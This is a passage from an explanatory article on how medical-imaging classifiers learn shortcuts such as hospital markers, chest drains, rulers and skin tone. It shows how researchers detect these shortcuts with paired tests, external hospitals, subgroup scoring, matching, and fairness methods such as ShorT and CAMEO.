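A heat map is a quick way to check for a visible cue that the developer already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues advise making it from images that contain the cue and for the diagnosis that the cue accompanies. ICON is a better choice when several labelled cues tend to occur together, and OSCAR when the images are aligned and the suspected attribute has no obvious location. If nobody suspects a particular cue, generated images and expert reviewers can help identify candidates, including changes in colour or texture that a heat map would miss.

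Heat maps and concept tests can both point to a cue that the model does not use, and neither measures how many decisions a cue changes, so the developer still needs a paired test.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of pinker skin by shifting the colour of 20,260 dermoscopy images and comparing each classifier's scores before and after. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign, and Scanoma, a smartphone app, scored them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The descriptions predicted the size of the effect less well. The dermatologists had noted a consistent difference in pinkness most often, in 42% of image pairs, for a classifier modelled on the winner of a 2020 ISIC competition, but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, lowering its average score by 0.17.

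## Testing in other hospitals and on cases without the cue

A paired test measures how a model responds when one cue changes, but not how well it diagnoses patients when that cue doesn't help. Developers can measure this on real cases by using an external test set, scoring cases with the cue separately from cases without it, or assembling a test set in which the cue is equally common among patients with and without the disease.

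### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether neural networks that read X-rays work in new hospitals. They believed their paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, was the first to study this. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

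The researchers trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both. They held back a fifth of the patients at these two sites for testing and kept all the Indiana images as an external test set. The table gives the AUC on each test set.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
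| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one site did significantly worse at the other large site than at their own. Their results in Indiana were not significantly worse, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so those AUCs are imprecise. The network trained on both sites had the largest drop in AUC, from 0.931 on its internal test set to 0.815 in Indiana.

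That network scored 0.931 on the combined test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 on its two halves. The AUC depends on how the network ranks pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In the two full collections, 91% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from the NIH. In about 73% of pairs, therefore, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other patient is from the NIH. A network can rank all of these correctly by scoring every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Another 18% of pairs lie within Mount Sinai and 7% within the NIH. With the network's own results for those pairs, the total is

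0.73 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733 = 0.93,

which is almost exactly the AUC that Zech and colleagues reported. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

The drop in Indiana therefore mostly reflects an inflated internal score and doesn't mean that combining the two sites made the network worse. The combined network had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, but its confidence interval, from 0.745 to 0.885, is too wide to establish that the extra data helped.

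A network can use the hospital as a cue only if it can recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network only to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It responded strongly to the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. Covering the markers would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

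A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the ward patients had pneumonia compared with 32.8% of the emergency patients. Even a model that a hospital builds only for its own use can therefore learn the same kind of shortcut.

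The pneumonia networks could recognise the hospital without using it to predict disease. To test whether they used it, the researchers drew five samples, each with 10,000 NIH and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. In every sample, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the proportion with pneumonia at each site varied.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
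|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals had equal disease rates, knowing the hospital did not help predict the diagnosis, and the internal and external AUCs were almost the same. The more the rates differed, the higher the internal AUC rose, but the Indiana AUC did not improve. The Indiana AUCs seem to fall, but their confidence intervals overlap. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop, because the researchers changed only the link between hospital and disease.

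### COVID-19 images from separate sources

The link between source and diagnosis is strongest when every diseased patient comes from one source and every healthy patient from another. Several teams built COVID-19 datasets this way early in the pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced the approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combining 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with the NIH collection as negatives. Anything that distinguished the two sources, such as the style of a marker, then predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

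A second dataset, made for comparison, came from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Its negative images came from a single hospital and its positive images from several, and the two collections covered different periods. The dataset had seemed safer because all the images came from one region and one research team had published them.

The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it, but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. (If this means half of the AUC's distance above 0.5, an AUC of 0.98 would fall to 0.74.) Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on Spanish test images and poorly on the first dataset, so taking images from one region had not solved the problem.

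DeGrave and colleagues then checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks' performance fell about as much, so network size did not explain it. The researchers also tested whether the drop occurred because the published X-rays showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. The drop remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

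Heat maps highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders, as well as the lungs. The researchers then edited individual X-rays, as in a paired test. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 for the positive one. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Because these are individual examples, they show that the networks could respond strongly to such cues, but not how much overall performance depended on each one.

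How a collection is assembled seems to matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists. It found no such differences in three collections curated by medical professionals, though these could contain other cues.

### Scoring cases with and without the cue

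A developer who suspects a particular cue can also learn a lot from the existing test set, without images from other hospitals. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that detected pneumothorax in the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so that the researchers could score the images with and without drains separately.

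| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

The weakness was hard to see in the overall score because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. If both groups are compared with the same patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by group size. Here that would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or 0.91. The published value is 0.87, so the three AUCs probably weren't calculated from exactly the same images or labels, but either way the cases with drains have the most influence on the overall AUC.

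At the threshold in the table, the network missed 1% of the treated cases and 15% of the untreated ones. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and is at little risk from the pneumothorax, but an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. An emergency department would need the network mainly for patients who don't yet have a drain, the group in which it did worse. Murali and colleagues later found a similar gap in the network described in the first section.

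Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that part of the gap may come from the difficulty of the cases rather than from the network's reliance on drains, since small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see and radiologists often miss them too. Their paper also describes a hip-fracture network that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, a difference that can be explained without a shortcut. A paired test can separate difficulty from reliance on drains. Whatever the cause, the low score for untreated patients is a problem for a hospital deciding whether to use the network.

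The choice of comparison group also affects the result. In the invented clinic from earlier sections, rulers appear in 40% of malignant and 10% of benign photographs. We again assume that the network achieves an AUC of 0.900 from the lesion alone and adjusts its score optimally for the ruler, and that lesions are equally difficult to classify with and without a ruler.

| Malignant cases | Benign cases | AUC |
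|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.917 |
| With ruler | All | 0.969 |
| Without ruler | All | 0.882 |
| With ruler | With ruler | 0.900 |
| Without ruler | Without ruler | 0.900 |
| Without ruler | With ruler | 0.720 |

When the developer compares malignant cases with all the benign ones, the ruler alone creates the gap between AUCs of 0.969 and 0.882. When both sides have a ruler, or neither does, the ruler can't help, and the AUC reflects only how well the classifier judges the lesion. The last row shows the reliance on the ruler most clearly, because there the ruler points to the wrong answer. A developer should therefore divide both malignant and benign cases by whether the cue is present, and report sensitivity for the two malignant groups and specificity for the two benign groups at the product's threshold.

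Some of these groups will be small. The first section's random test set of 200 photographs contained only ten benign lesions with a ruler. If a model classifies seven of them correctly, its specificity for that group is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 93%. With 70 correct out of 100, the interval would run from 60% to 79%. Developers may need to collect extra cases for the rare groups, because enlarging a random sample adds few of them.

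Calculating separate scores also requires someone to have identified the cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find weak groups automatically by sorting the pneumothorax images into clusters according to the network's internal values. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. Someone who compared the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the drains. However, the method failed to separate the known weak group in a collection of bone X-rays, so a network may still have a weak group when no cluster looks suspicious.

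A later network, trained to recognise many different findings on chest X-rays, did better at detecting pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.981 for ordinary pneumothorax and statistically non-inferior performance in every subgroup they examined, treating an AUC difference of more than 0.05 as clinically significant. The failure with drains is therefore avoidable, although the researchers did not isolate which part of the training prevented it. Developers can also score a model by sex, race or skin tone in this way, but it is harder to decide whether a model should use such attributes.

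### Matching patients on the suspected cues

Dividing cases into groups becomes impractical when there are many suspected cues, since ten yes-or-no cues produce 1,024 combinations for each diagnosis. Matching is an alternative. The developer pairs each diseased case with a healthy one that is as similar as possible in all the recorded cues, and tests the model on these pairs.

The procedure is simple with a single cue. The first section's 1,000 photographs include 200 malignant and 50 benign lesions with a ruler, and 300 malignant and 450 benign lesions without one. The developer can pair malignant with benign lesions to form 50 pairs with rulers and 300 pairs without, for a matched set of 700 photographs. The rule that uses only the ruler is right about 50 malignant and 300 benign lesions in this set, exactly half of the total. The network in the table above would have an AUC of 0.887 on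 the matched set, slightly below the 0.900 it would reach by ignoring the ruler, because it still adjusts its scores for a cue that no longer helps to identify malignant lesions.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, applied matching to hip X-rays. Their dataset recorded five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls) and 14 hospital variables, including the scanner, the department and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. From the X-ray alone, their models identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.00, priority orders with 0.79 and fractures with 0.78. The hospital variables without the X-ray predicted fractures better, with an AUC of 0.89.

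The test set contained 207 X-rays with a fracture. The researchers compared these with four sets of about 200 X-rays without a fracture, each chosen in a different way. For each comparison, they set the threshold so that the model found roughly three quarters of the fractures.

| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 49 of 209 (23%) |
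| Similar age and sex | 0.76 | 68 of 198 (34%) |
| Similar in all patient variables | 0.67 | 95 of 209 (45%) |
| Similar in all patient and hospital variables | 0.53 | 128 of 204 (63%) |

Every row uses the same fracture cases, so the decline comes entirely from changes in the comparison group. Once the healthy patients resembled the fracture patients in personal characteristics and in how the hospital had handled them, the model could no longer distinguish the two groups. The last AUC is given in the paper's text as 0.52, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.58, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

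Some of this decline occurs because matching on patient variables removes genuine risk factors, such as a recent fall, which makes a fracture more likely. A model could reasonably use a fall to estimate risk, but a doctor who already knows about it would count the same evidence twice by adding the model's score. The further drop from 0.67 to 0.53 is stronger evidence of shortcuts, because the scanner and the priority of the order do not cause fractures. The researchers added all the hospital variables together, so the test does not identify which ones mattered most.

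A model that really detects fractures can still do well on matched cases. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on the hip-fracture network mentioned above, which another team had built in Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 on both random and fully matched cases. However, the Adelaide records contained fewer variables, and matching cannot remove the effect of a cue that nobody recorded.

The models also differed in how their developers trained them. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, left it unchanged and fitted a simple classifier to its output. The network's general-purpose features may capture the overall look of a scanner's images more easily than a thin fracture line, so the poor result may not be typical of networks trained to detect fractures.

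### When a drop has other causes

A model can do worse on new images without having learned a shortcut. In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* (2025), Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues tested the commercial classifier Moleanalyzer-Pro on 350 lesions from the university hospital in Heidelberg. Each lesion had both an ordinary close-up photograph and a dermoscopy image, the kind the developers had used to train the network.

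| Images of the same 350 lesions | Correct | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopy | 79.7% | 88.2% | 69.0% | 0.866 |
| Close-up | 68.9% | 60.5% | 79.4% | 0.780 |

The patients and diagnoses were the same, so neither can explain the difference. The network was right only on the dermoscopy image for 76 lesions and only on the close-up for 38, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance (McNemar statistic 12.7). The simplest explanation is that close-ups show less diagnostic detail and the network had not learned to interpret them. It would probably have done worse on close-ups even if it had relied only on medically sound features of dermoscopy images.

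Part of the drop came from the cut-off. Most kinds of lesion received lower scores in close-ups, so fewer cancers exceeded the standard cut-off of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.310, sensitivity rose to 69.7% and specificity fell to 74.8%, which corresponds to about 72% correct. This improvement is somewhat inflated because Vollmer and colleagues chose the new cut-off on the same images. The study also doesn't rule out shortcuts in the network, because the researchers cropped the close-ups to reduce skin markings and dark corners and did not test individual cues.

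Images from another hospital can differ in other ways. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too ill to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The networks may have lost accuracy at other sites partly because "pneumonia" meant something different there, or because the patients were less ill.

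A developer can attribute a drop in performance to a shortcut only with evidence that links the drop to the cue. Zech and colleagues had such evidence because the gap nearly disappeared when both training hospitals had the same disease rate. DeGrave and colleagues changed the labels and the networks, found that the gap remained, and then altered the suspected cues directly. Without such checks, a lower external AUC shows only that the model works less well at the new hospital.

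### Shortcuts that work in other hospitals too

A good external result does not rule out a shortcut, because hospitals often have the same habits. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, and they use portable scanners for patients too ill to be moved, who may be more likely to have pneumonia. Zech and colleagues warn that models using such cues could do well in many hospitals and still be of little use to doctors. A network that recognises drains could have an excellent AUC at an external hospital where most pneumothorax patients already have a drain, but miss new cases in that hospital's emergency department.

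DeGrave and colleagues found signs that COVID-19 images from different hospitals shared cues. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, in new hospitals as well as in the original ones. The difference in how patients were positioned also appeared in both datasets. Some of the accuracy that the networks kept in new hospitals could therefore have come from these cues. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the half that remained in new hospitals depended on shared cues.

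Developers can reduce this problem by choosing external hospitals that differ in their habits as well as their patients. For a model suspected of using rulers, a clinic that measures every lesion and one that measures none would be more informative than ten clinics that measure only the worrying ones. Developers should use the same threshold at every clinic and report each clinic's sensitivity and specificity as well as the AUC. If all the available clinics have the same habit, developers can divide the images into those with the cue and those without it, and score each group separately.

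## Deciding whether age, sex, race or skin tone is a shortcut

A ruler has no effect on whether the mole beside it is cancerous, so a model that relies on rulers has clearly learned a shortcut. Age, sex, race and skin tone are harder to judge. A network can often detect them in the image, and they may predict the diagnosis only because of how the data was collected, for example if the cancer images came from a hospital with older patients. But they may also affect a patient's risk of disease. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) notes that melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin, and breast cancer in women.

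### Age as a risk factor and as a shortcut

Melanoma becomes more common with age, so a model may have good reason to give a lesion a higher score in an older patient. In a hypothetical clinic, the odds that an examined lesion is a melanoma are 1 to 10 for patients over 60 and 1 to 40 for patients under 40. One lesion's appearance is ten times as common among melanomas as among harmless moles, whatever the patient's age. Multiplying the odds by 10 gives a melanoma probability of 50% if the patient is over 60 and 20% if the patient is under 40, so the correct probability depends on age even when the lesion looks the same.

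Now suppose the developer took the melanomas from a cancer hospital and many moles from a student health service. In the combined images, the odds of melanoma for the two age groups differ by a factor of 16 instead of 4. A model that learned this difference, but was right about older patients, would give the younger patient a probability of about 6% instead of 20%. If the clinic refers everyone above 10%, it will send that patient home. Age is a real risk factor here, but the model gives it too much weight. Brown and colleagues call this stereotyping when the extra weight comes at the expense of more direct clinical evidence.

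Lower sensitivity in younger patients does not prove that a model overuses age. Suppose a model uses age exactly as the clinic's rates justify and has an AUC of 0.90 within each age group, with scores that follow bell curves of equal width. At the 10% threshold, it finds 80% of the melanomas in older patients but 53% of those in younger ones, because a younger patient's lesion has to look more suspicious to reach 10%. The developer has to find out whether the model's use of age causes such a gap and, if so, whether the true risks justify it.

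### What a network can read from a scan

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to recognise patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social rather than biological category. They used three large chest X-ray collections. The AUC for recognising Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 on test images from the collection used for training and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other collections. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists generally believe they cannot recognise race from such images.

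The researchers tested whether other patient characteristics could explain the predictions of race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density with 0.54 and the recorded diseases with 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. However, a network trained on X-rays in which the racial groups had the same mix of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. This may mean that disease contributes more than the recorded diagnoses suggest, or that balancing the data left too few images to train the network well.

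They also degraded the chest X-rays to see when the information disappeared.

| Change to the X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Reduced to 160 by 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Reduced to 4 by 4 pixels | Above chance |
| Brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Noise added | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Areas marked by heat maps covered | At least 0.67 |

After a filter removed everything but fine detail, the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise the pictures as X-rays, but networks could still identify race from them. Networks could usually identify race almost as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole.

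These results show that information about race is available to a network, but a network trained to diagnose disease might not use it. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they established no new differences in diagnostic performance, but also write that models "appear to make use of this capability". They base this on earlier reports that X-ray models miss disease more often in Black patients, not on a test of their own. Zech and colleagues needed a separate experiment to find out whether pneumonia networks that could recognise the hospital used that information.

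The finding may not hold for every kind of scan either. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos but predicted race less accurately, apparently by relying on other patient characteristics.

### Testing whether unfair errors depend on the attribute

Brown and colleagues developed a test, called ShorT, of whether a network uses an attribute such as age, and tried it first on networks that detect fluid around the lungs in NIH chest X-rays. They began by using a linear probe to measure how much information about age an ordinary diagnostic network contained. The probe's estimates of age were wrong by 11.9 years on average, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained directly to predict age and 13.6 years for guessing the mean age for everyone.

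They then measured unfairness by how quickly sensitivity and the false-alarm rate changed with age. On their scale, 0 means no steady change, and 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade of age.

Next, they gave the network a second output that predicted age from the same internal values as the diagnosis. During training, they multiplied the adjustments from this output by a chosen number. A positive number made the network encode age more strongly, and a negative number made it discard information about age. They trained 125 networks, using 25 different numbers and five random starting points for each.

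Finally, they checked whether the networks that encoded age more strongly were also less fair. If so, they concluded that the networks were using age as a shortcut. They repeated the experiment after removing some training images to increase or eliminate the age difference between patients with and without fluid. In the table, a negative correlation means that networks with smaller errors in predicting age were less fair.

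| Training images | Age difference | AUC of ordinary network | Correlation of age error with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | Removed | 0.883 | 0.12, not significant |

The amount of age information a network encoded was, on its own, a poor guide to its fairness. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced images and 47% in those trained on biased images. In a second application, detecting enlarged hearts in CheXpert X-rays, networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (correlation 0.47). Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

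For skin images, Brown and colleagues tested the diagnosis of acne, not cancer. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The network encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age did not significantly change its fairness (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). The network's use of age may therefore not explain the missed cases. Acne may look different in older people, or the training images may have included too few of them. But the correlation was close to significant, so a small shortcut effect is still possible.

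ShorT does not measure the size of a shortcut's effect. It also defines a shortcut more broadly, as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. This matters because legitimate use of age can also produce unequal sensitivity, as in the invented clinic. In the original X-ray data, reducing the age information made the networks slightly fairer but less accurate. They may have lost a useful risk factor, or the procedure may have damaged other medical information.

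### What happened when researchers removed the attribute

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 3,456 networks trained on Boston's MIMIC-CXR X-rays. They used linear probes to measure how strongly each network encoded age, race or sex, and compared the rates of missed disease between groups. For the label "no finding", a miss means the network called an ill patient healthy.

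Yang and colleagues found that networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. These results are compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding that networks with similar encoding can differ in fairness. Brown and colleagues compared collections in which age predicted the diagnosis to different degrees, whereas Yang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same collection, where the attribute was equally useful to all of them.

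For enlarged hearts, ordinary networks' rates of missed disease differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some training methods closed this gap with little change in AUC, including adversarial training, which penalises a network for encoding the attribute. But calibration worsened. When a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% probability of disease have the disease. For "no finding", networks with more equal error rates across age groups had less equal calibration (correlation −0.85).

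The gains did not carry over reliably to five other X-ray collections. Networks with a high AUC in Boston generally did well elsewhere, but small gaps between groups in Boston did not always mean small gaps elsewhere. For fluid and age, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

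One network trained at Stanford called almost the same share of ill women and ill men healthy when tested there. In Boston, that share rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which created a gap of 3.2 points. A developer could not have seen this in the Stanford test results.

Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a network using only results from Boston. Picking the network that encoded the least information about the attribute led to smaller gaps elsewhere than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training also gave the smallest gaps elsewhere of the training methods they compared. Both results are averages over 42 combinations of collection, label and attribute, so they don't guarantee an improvement in any particular hospital.

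The gaps to correct were smaller in skin images. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same study, reports gaps below 2% for age and sex on 32,259 ISIC images. On 6,800 eye photographs, the rate of missed retinal disease differed by 43 percentage points between two age groups. The study did not examine skin tone.

### Too few dark-skin images, or reliance on background tone

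A skin classifier can fail on dark skin because it was trained on too few images of cancer on dark skin to learn what to look for. It can also fail because it uses the colour of the surrounding skin as evidence for or against cancer. More images of dark skin could solve the first problem, but they could make the second worse if most of them showed benign lesions.

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset, 656 photographs of biopsied lesions from Stanford clinics. They recorded each patient's Fitzpatrick type, a six-step scale based on how skin burns and tans. The table compares types I and II (light) with types V and VI (dark) for three classifiers: ModelDerm, DeepDerm (the Stanford reproduction) and a network trained on the HAM10000 dermoscopy images.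 The thresholds came from the classifiers' original tests.

| Classifier | AUC, light / dark | Sensitivity, light / dark | Specificity, light / dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 / 0.55 | 41% / 12% | 75% / 89% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 / 0.50 | 69% / 23% | 38% / 68% |
| HAM10000 network | 0.72 / 0.57 | 2% / 6% | 99% / 99% |

The classifiers had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on their original test sets, so they did much worse here even on light skin. The collection contains rare diseases and benign lesions that had worried a doctor enough to order a biopsy. Three dermatologists who judged the photographs also did worse on dark skin, with a combined AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 on light skin.

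The researchers matched the light-skin and dark-skin groups by age, sex, date and, as far as possible, diagnosis. However, 32 of the 48 cancers on dark skin were uncommon types, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. When they counted only common diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared, with AUCs of 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark. DeepDerm still had a gap (0.64 on light and 0.55 on dark), as did the HAM10000 network (0.75 and 0.62). These figures are imprecise because only 16 dark-skin cancers were left.

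Further training on part of the collection closed the gap. DeepDerm then reached an AUC of 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark, and the HAM10000 network reached 0.74 and 0.77. This suggests that much of the gap came from a lack of suitable training images. Three training methods meant to make DeepDerm equally reliable across groups did not close the gap, but the researchers had defined those groups by image source and diagnosis, not skin tone.

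Reliance on background tone may also have contributed. ModelDerm and DeepDerm had lower sensitivity and higher specificity on dark skin, which would happen if a dark background lowered every score. But lowering all the dark-skin scores by the same amount would not change the AUC within that group, so background tone cannot be the whole explanation.

Rulers and markings may also affect DeepDerm, which was wrong more often on images that contained them (correlation −0.20). Daneshjou and colleagues point out that fewer dark-skin images had these artefacts, so the artefacts don't explain DeepDerm's worse overall performance on dark skin. But if rulers raise DeepDerm's malignancy scores, their absence could still account for some of the missed cancers.

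More recent reviews indicate that the problem persists. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pools several studies and finds that AUC is 0.07 lower on darker skin. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* still describes dark skin as under-represented in HAM10000 and the ISIC archive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* cites an assessment in which only 2.1% of images had a skin-type label, so developers often cannot check how a classifier performs on different skin types.

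### Changing only the skin around the lesion

Attia and Mukherjee tested background tone directly. Their method, CAMEO, uses heat maps from a trained classifier to estimate where the lesion is, ignoring the corner where rulers often appear in HAM10000. It leaves the estimated lesion unchanged and repaints the rest of the image with an artificial skin texture in one of six tones. They trained a new classifier on 774 melanomas, 774 other lesions and repainted versions of both.

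They then showed the classifiers 150 lesions, each on all six backgrounds. An ordinary classifier's decision changed in 19.8% of the combinations, and the CAMEO classifier's in 5.4%. On 342 unedited test images, the ordinary classifier was 84.8% accurate and the CAMEO classifier 83.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they repeated the experiment with five random starting points, repainting the test images lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points and the CAMEO classifier's by 2.1.

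This comparison favours CAMEO, because its classifier had seen the same kind of editing in training. Realistic skin tones were also unnecessary, since a classifier trained with random backgrounds classified 81.6% of the repainted images correctly, compared with 81.0% for the CAMEO classifier. HAM10000 contains mostly light skin, so the ordinary classifier had little chance to learn to associate dark skin with a diagnosis. Its decisions may have changed because the images were unfamiliar.

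The estimated lesion areas were also inaccurate. On average, they overlapped with dermatologists' outlines in only 42% of the area that the two covered together, so some edits probably altered the lesion or left original skin around it.

Of 100 real images of dark skin, the CAMEO classifier classified 66 correctly and the ordinary one 64. A third classifier, trained on the full HAM10000 training set without balancing the diagnoses, classified 82 correctly, even though it had done worst on the unedited test images. On the 63 dark-skin images that most resembled the training data, CAMEO's AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary classifier. CAMEO made the classifier's decisions more stable when the background changed, but there is no good evidence that it improved diagnosis in dark-skinned patients. A network cannot learn what melanoma looks like on dark skin from images with repainted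 backgrounds, because the lesions still come from light-skinned patients.

### Removing the attribute or using it openly

Researchers disagree about whether to remove attribute information. Yang and colleagues' results from other hospitals favour removing it. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that information about race can be removed, because it was spread throughout the scans and survived every reasonable edit. They recommend checking performance by race and designing models to produce equal outcomes. However, they edited the images, whereas adversarial training changes what the network encodes. Adversarial training may never remove all the information, but removing some of it can still reduce the gaps between groups.

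Removing information about an attribute can also discard a genuine risk factor. Yang and colleagues argue that if an attribute directly causes disease, a model's reliance on it should match its true effect. Race may affect disease only indirectly, for example through poverty, and that relationship can vary between places. They would let the people who deploy the model decide whether to use race as a stand-in for such causes. Brown and colleagues treat race as similar to a spurious correlation, so they consider any use of it likely to be a shortcut.

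In the invented melanoma clinic, the well-calibrated model found 80% of melanomas in older patients and 53% in younger ones. To find 80% in both groups, the clinic would have to refer younger patients at a predicted probability of 2.7% instead of 10%, and many more young people with harmless moles would have biopsies. A shortcut test cannot settle whether to make that change, because the choice depends on how the clinic weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy.

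A developer could also keep age out of the image model and add it in a separate step. The model might estimate that the lesion's appearance multiplies the odds of melanoma by 10, and the clinic would apply this to its own odds for the patient's age, such as 1 to 10 or 1 to 40. Doctors could then see how much age contributed, and another clinic could substitute its own rates without retraining the model. The image model must not already adjust for age, or the calculation would count age twice. Brown and colleagues' work on balanced X-ray networks suggests that such a model need not be less accurate, but it did not test melanoma.

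Skin tone is harder to separate this way because it affects how disease looks as well as the risk. Attia and Mukherjee note that redness can look purple, brown or grey on dark skin. A network with no information about the surrounding skin tone could misread these colours. Developers need photographs of confirmed cancers on dark skin to check whether it reads them correctly, and the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset contains only 48 from patients with skin types V and VI.

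## Removing cues from the images and the dataset

Developers who know that rulers predict the diagnosis in their images can try to break that association before training another model. The most direct way is to change how clinics take photographs. With existing images, developers can add or discard cases, remove the area around the lesion, erase artefacts, or paste artefacts into both benign and malignant images.

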